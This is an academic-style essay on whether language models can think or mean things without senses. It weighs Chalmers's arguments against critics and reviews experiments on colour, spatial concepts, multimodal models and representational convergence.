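All this assumes that reading text is not itself a kind of sensing. Chalmers finds three strands in the notion of a sense. Text clearly has one of them, since it is input from the outside world. It arguably lacks the other two, because a language model receives it as a string of separate units rather than in analog form, and nothing suggests that receiving it involves rich sensory experience.

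Under Chalmers's working definition, which requires only one strand, text counts as a sense, so language models are not pure thinkers. The first premise of the argument against them, that they lack sensory capacities, is then false. A narrower definition may make the first premise true, but a pure thinker/talker would be a counterexample to the second premise, that thought requires such capacities. To rescue the argument, a critic needs a definition of sensing that excludes text and a reason why thought requires sensing of that kind.

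### Whether a thinker can borrow its grounding

Several authors have worked on this question without presenting their work as a reply to the address. They mostly agree that text contains information about the world because people with senses wrote it, but they disagree about whether a system that relies entirely on people's contact with the world can mean anything by its words.

In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad argues through a dialogue with GPT-4 that ChatGPT doesn't understand anything, though he admits to surprise at how well it performs. He still regards grounding through definitions as parasitic on direct sensorimotor grounding, which comes from perceiving and acting. He therefore distinguishes two versions of Turing's test. A machine passes T2 if nobody can tell its conversation from a person's. To pass T3, it must also be a robot that deals with the world as a person does, with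 its words connected to what it perceives and does.

Harnad prefers T3 because Searle's Chinese Room argument does not work against it. Searle could carry out a program by hand, but he could not become a robot by doing so, because seeing and moving are not just computation. This shows at most that one argument against machine understanding fails for robots, not that the robot understands. Harnad thinks that understanding also involves a feeling that no behavioural test can detect.

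Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue for a similar conclusion more abstractly in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents processes as arrows between objects, to compare how people and language models get from a question to claims about the world. The human route includes an arrow x: H → W, which stands for experience and runs from a person's state of knowledge, H, to the ways the world might be, W. The model's route has no such arrow. It runs from a prompt to an output string, which a human reader then interprets as a claim. They conclude that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. In their view, a model learns only that people *say* Paris is the capital of France.

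The diagram makes this position precise but gives it little independent support, because Floridi and colleagues assign interpretation to the human reader from the start. They also allow that people can learn about Paris from documents and conversation. Someone who has never been there relies on other people's contact with the city, just as a model does. The difference must then be that a human reader has direct experience of *something* and belongs to a community where people answer for what they say. Floridi and colleagues appeal to both, but they don't explain why experience of other things should be necessary for thinking about Paris. They also don't think cameras or robot bodies have solved the problem for current systems, since these systems still process digital representations.

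In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that borrowed grounding can be enough. They set two conditions for a system's internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of other people's words, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. They argue that a model can meet the second condition when developers train it further to give accurate answers, because accuracy depends on the world. More tentatively, they suggest that learning to predict text is sometimes enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop internal states that track the board, because tracking it improves the predictions.

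On this account, senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A system that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot does not by itself change what the model's states are about. Floridi and his co-authors reply that any such tracking still depends on the grounding that people put into the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this dependence and call it a substantial difference from the biological case, but deny that it prevents reference. Their conclusion is also weaker than Chalmers's, because they say explicitly that a system could have states about the world without having a mind or understanding language.

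Cappelen and Dever (2025) give the boldest defence in *Going Whole Hog*. They answer the objection that a language model has no causal contact with the world by arguing that it has contact through what people write, just as people have contact through their sense organs. What others write also lets people talk about Plato, or about mountains they have never visited. Another objection is that a person who distrusts a report can go and look, while a model can only read more reports. Cappelen and Dever reply that further reports can settle doubts about earlier ones, and that nobody can check all their evidence against something that is not evidence.

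This reply is good as far as causal contact goes. Cappelen and Dever think they hardly need it, however, because they take it as an observed fact that ChatGPT tells people things about Paris, and conclude that it must have whatever reference requires. They give the judgments of hundreds of millions of users far more weight than anyone's reaction to a story about an octopus. But Bender and Koller already explain such judgments by saying that users supply the meaning themselves, and the number of users does not show that this explanation is wrong.

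Even if text can connect a model to the world, other arguments against machine thought remain. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang (2024) argue that language models do not think, because if they did, they would have to be mostly rational, yet they would constantly draw conclusions about the world from beliefs that are only about patterns of words. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) answer that bad inferences are still inferences, so an irrational thinker still thinks. They suggest that models, if they think at all, probably do so only by association. Chalmers's case against the sense-thought thesis does not refute Stoljar and Zhang's argument, but if words learned from text can refer to things, it is less plausible that a model's beliefs would be only about words.

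## What text alone teaches a model, and what senses add

Bender and Koller deny that anything could learn what a word means from text alone, even if the word's history can connect it to the world. Chalmers answers them in the slides for his talk *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), in a part he left out of the printed address. He grants that text does not fix its own meaning, since the same strings could in principle mean many different things. But he thinks text can be good evidence of what it means, because hypotheses about the world and the meanings of words can explain why people wrote what they did. Similarly, he argues, our experience doesn't prove that an external world exists, but the existence of such a world explains our experience.

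### A map of the subway

Chalmers imagines a huge body of questions and answers about the New York subway, including one that says City Hall is three stops downtown from 8th Street on the N, R or W line. Suppose other answers put Prince Street one stop downtown from 8th Street, and Canal Street two. A model could memorise each answer, but a line of twenty stations has 380 possible trips, and one list of the stations in order covers them all. With the list, the model could also answer questions that never came up in training, such as how to get from Prince Street to City Hall. Because training favours whatever improves prediction, Chalmers expects a sophisticated model to develop something like this list, and eventually a map of the network.

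Chalmers calls the map a world model, meaning a set of entities and properties that stand in a certain structure. A meaning model links the language to the map. For example, the name "City Hall" denotes one station and the phrase "is on the R line" denotes a property, so the sentence "City Hall is on the R line" is true if and only if that station has that property.

The map leaves some things open. If you reverse the order of the stations and swap the meanings of "uptown" and "downtown", every answer about the line stays the same. More text would rule out some of these alternatives, but Newman's objection applies even to a complete map, because anything with the same structure would fit it. Chalmers accepts that some indeterminacy may remain, and hopes that a structural account of both meaning and the world will keep it small. The causal history of the words could also reduce it, since the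 people who wrote the answers had ridden the trains.

As evidence that text can be informative in this way, Chalmers points out that language models learn to translate between two human languages from large amounts of text in each, without paired sentences. He adds that the method is fallible and depends on the particular languages.

The slides also argue, more ambitiously, that an algorithm that minimized errors in predicting text would plausibly need deep models of the world and genuine thought, so enough training should eventually produce a thinker. Chalmers notes that a critic could deny that any neural network can think, or that training would ever find the right algorithm. A critic could also hold that an algorithm that doesn't think might predict text just as well. The subway example barely answers this last objection, because route-planning software contains a map of the subway and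 few people believe that it thinks. The example better answers the narrower claim that text holds too little information about what words stand for.

### Colours and directions

If Chalmers is right about the subway, models that have only seen text should pick up the structure of things they have never sensed. In the printed address, he cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues on colours and spatial directions. He takes it to suggest that a text-only model acquires a representational space "near-isomorphic" to a multimodal model's (almost identical in structure). But of the two experimental papers he cites, one compared text models with measured human colour space and the other compared them with grids and colour codes, so neither compared them with multimodal models.

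In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used 330 colour samples named by 51 people to place 18 common colour words in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They ranked all the pairs of words by similarity, once in CIELAB and once inside the text-only models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. BERT's best layer reached 0.26 when the words appeared in ordinary sentences, and the highest score for any model was 0.33. Shuffling the colours removed the effect, so the agreement was real, but it was far too weak to call the models' colour structure nearly isomorphic to CIELAB's.

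A second method gave a more favourable result. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the models' representations to CIELAB and found that it explained far more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colours. The margin was about 0.75 for BERT, out of a practical maximum of roughly 1. Simple counts of which words occur near each colour word did almost as well, at 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the structure of colour is evidently present in how people write about it, and even a simple learner can find it.

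Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could work out a whole set of concepts from a few examples. They wrote small worlds as text, such as a grid of zeros with a single 1 in the top right corner, labelled "northeast". After giving a model examples such as "north" and "east", they asked it to label "south" and "west". For colours, they paired names with the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen.

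The models might have memorised similar grids and colour codes from the web. To check for this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. If "north" now points east, "south" has to point west, and a model that relies on the relations between the words should do as well as before. In a third condition they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed those relations. GPT-3, the largest model, gave these shares of correct answers for concepts missing from its examples:

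| Concepts | Original world | Rotated | Random | Guessing among the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

The scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Even so, GPT-3 did almost as well when the world was rotated, which is good evidence that it used the relations between the words. The much smaller GPT-2 models never got more than 14% right. These models are now very old, and GPT-3's successors would probably do much better. But the test "worlds" were themselves text, so the experiment shows that a model can match one structure to another and doesn't show whether it could recognise north or red through a camera.

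Merullo et al. (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, came closer to the comparison Chalmers describes. They trained a single linear map to carry image representations from a vision model to a text-only language model, which they left unchanged. Given images this way, the language model performed competitively. This supports Chalmers's remark that it takes surprisingly little extra training to adapt a text model to other kinds of input.

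### GPT-4 with and without vision

Chalmers's other evidence is exam results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 34 exams and coding tests with scores for GPT-4 with and without vision. The two versions tied on 25, the version with vision scored higher on seven, and the version without it scored higher on two. Both scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. Vision raised the score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination from 157 to 163, which moved GPT-4 from about the 62nd percentile to the 80th. On a chemistry olympiad, the version without vision scored 38 and the version with it scored 36.

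Part of this agreement comes from the way OpenAI ran the tests. For questions with written answers, its staff described any pictures in words, ran GPT-4 once, and used the same result for both versions, so those questions could not have revealed a difference. In most multiple-choice exams, the version without vision got only a meaningless file name in place of each picture, so it sometimes lacked information that the other version had. OpenAI also withheld the details of GPT-4's training, so it is hard to know whether the version without vision had never learned from images or merely could not see any during the exam. The scores show that a model can do very well on academic exams without looking at pictures, but they are much weaker evidence of what a model gains from having learned from pictures.

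### What people know about flowers

Exams test knowledge that people have written down at length. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge that people write about less, using about 4,442 words that people had rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through a given sense, such as a flower through smell, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body. Xu and colleagues had two models trained on text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini, rate the words on the same scales.

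They then tested whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. The text-only models reached that level in 6 of 14 cases on the seven scales not tied to a sense or movement, and in none of 22 on the eleven sensory and motor scales. GPT-4 reached it on all seven non-sensory scales and six of the eleven sensory and motor ones, but Gemini, which had also learned from images, reached it on none of the eleven.

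GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision, and this relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in its gains. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. The pattern suggests that images helped, but the models in each pair differ in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of images.

The results fit Chalmers's view that a thinker with only language would be weakest on sensory and bodily concepts. They fit less well with his suggestion that senses add little to performance. The ratings are answers to verbal questions, and a being that had never smelled anything could in principle learn from other people how important smell is to the concept of a flower.

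Abstract concepts are difficult for models too. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments with 21 models in which people had listed the properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. It also cites work in which models approximated people's ratings of how emotional or sensory a word is, so some of the gap may come from what models mention rather than what they have learned.

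### Whether text and image models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on the same representation of reality as they improve, whatever kind of data they learn from. If true, the hypothesis would support Chalmers's claim about near-isomorphic spaces much better than the studies he cites. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models converge on a shared semantic structure, which also reflects fine distinctions in human judgments.

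Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the evidence for full convergence is weak. The standard measure compares an image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and counts how many captioned images appear in both lists. The average overlap was 13.5% with 1,024 images to choose from. It fell to 0.8% with 15 million, while pairs of models of the same kind still overlapped by 35% to 62%. Given a captioned picture of a car, both models may pick the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision model may pick a car seen from the same angle and the language model a car of the same make.

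Captions leave out most of what a picture contains, so Koepke and colleagues tested whether longer ones, of up to 500 words, would increase the agreement between language and vision models. Agreement improved at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the whole ordering of similarities, it reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that, among recent language models, higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer come with closer agreement with vision models.

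This last finding depends partly on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that, among 21 language models, those with better scores on a general knowledge test did agree more with vision models when the captions were careful and informative (a correlation of 0.66). The trend held when the captions were cut to a tenth of their length. Agreement between text and image models passed 0.3 on such data, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these measurements again used ten neighbours among 1,024 images, the setting in which Koepke and colleagues say the measure detects only coarse agreement.

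The training method may matter as well as the data. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which LeCun proposed in 2022. These networks predict an internal representation of their data rather than the data itself. The paper contains a theorem that models trained this way on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training examples pair up the same states of one world. In its experiments, such a model needed 21.6 million samples to reach the alignment that next-word prediction reached with 900 million from the same corpus. If the training method does matter, part of the gap between text and vision comes from next-word prediction, and that part would not show that text lacks the information.

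Text teaches a model a good deal of the structure of the visible world, but the best current evidence is against near-isomorphism at the level of detail. Chalmers infers that systems with similar representational spaces will perform similarly. A difference in their spaces doesn't show that their performance must differ, because two systems can give the same answers while organising their information differently.

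### Holding information constant

Chalmers has another argument that does not depend on these measurements. He supposes that we write out all of a multimodal model's image data as text and give it to a pure language model of similar size and design. A powerful model could easily translate between the two formats, so he expects both models to perform about equally well on text tasks. On this view, any advantage from images comes from the extra information they contain, and sensing as such does not improve thinking. Chalmers accepts that the pure language model would still have indirect sensory grounding, because its text would include so much about what cameras and people had sensed.

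A fair test would need at least three models with the same design, size and amount of training. One would learn from ordinary text, one from the same text plus images, and one from the same text plus those images written out as numbers. Comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the format. Captions could not replace the numbers, because they leave out some of the information in the images. All three models would then take tests without pictures. None of the comparisons above meets these conditions.

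The format could easily matter in practice. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes about 150,000 numbers, and two pixels that touch in the picture may be hundreds of numbers apart in the text. As Koepke and colleagues point out, writing pixel values as text preserves the information but loses the structure that makes images useful to learn from. Chalmers can reply that his claim concerns models "powerful enough" to overcome this. But then no single result could refute the claim, because he could always say that the model was too weak. Repeating the test with larger and larger models would be more informative. If Chalmers is right, any advantage of the image format should shrink towards zero.

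### The New York debate

The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced a public debate for 24 March 2023 titled *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* LeCun, Lake and Browning were to argue yes, and Chalmers, Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan no.

The first team had already published its case, Lake in his paper with Murphy on word meaning, and Browning and LeCun in their essay on the limits of language, where they call the common sense of a model without a body "skin deep". On the other side, Pavlick had run experiments with directions and colours, and Lupyan had argued with Bodo Winter that people talk about abstract things all the time. Trott reports in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that Lupyan and Winter calculated a 95% chance that a five-word utterance contains a word at least as abstract as "freedom".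 It is hard to say what sensory experience would give such words their meaning.

Trott also describes research on people born blind, whose judgments about which colours are alike often correlate well with those of sighted people. In a 2021 study, some blind participants who were asked why polar bears are the colour they are said that the bears are black to absorb heat. They had the colour wrong but gave a sensible explanation. This shows how much people can learn about colour without seeing it, although blind people have other senses and so are not examples of thinkers with no senses at all.

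In his slides for the debate, Chalmers separates two things people might mean by "understanding". A system *b-understands* if it behaves as if it understands, and *e-understands* if it has the experience of understanding. He suggests that current models may do the first but not the second, and that asking whether they "really" understand beyond that becomes at some point a question about words. He concludes that language models do not need sensory grounding for thought and understanding in general, or to perform well enough on cognitive tasks, but do need it for some sorts of thought and understanding. When asking whether current models understand, he answers "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

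Bender and Koller have reason to object to this split. They define understanding as recovering what a speaker intends to convey, which is neither a behavior nor a feeling. On their definition, a model could behave perfectly and we would still have to find out whether it understands, so the dispute may not be only about words.

### The octopus after six years

In 2020 Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", as their octopus does when it has to advise someone facing a bear. As a forecast of what language models could not do, this has fared badly. Models now answer the bear question sensibly, and GPT-4 without vision scored at around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean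 and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

Defenders of the prediction can say that these systems did not learn from form alone, because developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers and often on images. The ratings do not explain GPT-4's exam scores, because OpenAI found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before that stage of training. Training on images is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Riemann proof does not test whether thought is possible without senses either, because Claude is a multimodal model and learned from text written by people who could see and hear.

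Defenders can also insist that no test so far has been sensitive enough, but unless they say in advance which test would be, the prediction rules out very little. Their claim that form cannot yield meaning is easier to defend, because it was always about more than performance. The subway example and the experiments on colour and direction count against the part that says text lacks the necessary information, but not against the part about speakers' intentions.

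### Image files and text files

Chalmers ends the address with a puzzle he does not claim to solve. It seems natural that a multimodal model might have sensory concepts, such as a full concept of red, that a text-only model lacks. Yet both models process long sequences of binary numbers, and a text-only model that receives an image file written out as text gets the same data and might process it in much the same way. The puzzle is why such a trivial difference in format should decide whether a system has the concept of red. It is less pressing for people, because human brains process pictures and language very differently.

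Chalmers considers three answers:

1. Neither kind of model can have sensory representations, experiences or concepts.
2. Both kinds can, at least when the text-only model is processing a suitable text version of an image file.
3. Only multimodal models can, because images and text play different roles in how these systems work.

He leans tentatively towards the second. If a text-only model handles such files very well, he thinks this might count as a sort of sensing. He also suggests that language models may blur the borders between sensing, thinking and understanding.

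If the second answer is right, Chalmers would have to qualify his claim that a being with only linguistic input could grasp *red* only in part, as Mary does in her black and white room. A text-only system that received the right numbers might have the full concept. Mary could read the same numbers in her room and still not know what red looks like, but Chalmers can say that her brain would process them as text rather than as a picture.

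Whether a model would do the same depends on how it is built. In Merullo et al.'s system, pictures pass through a separate vision model before they reach the language model, while numbers typed into a prompt would go straight to it. Because the processing differs from the start, the third answer looks more plausible than the second for a system like this.
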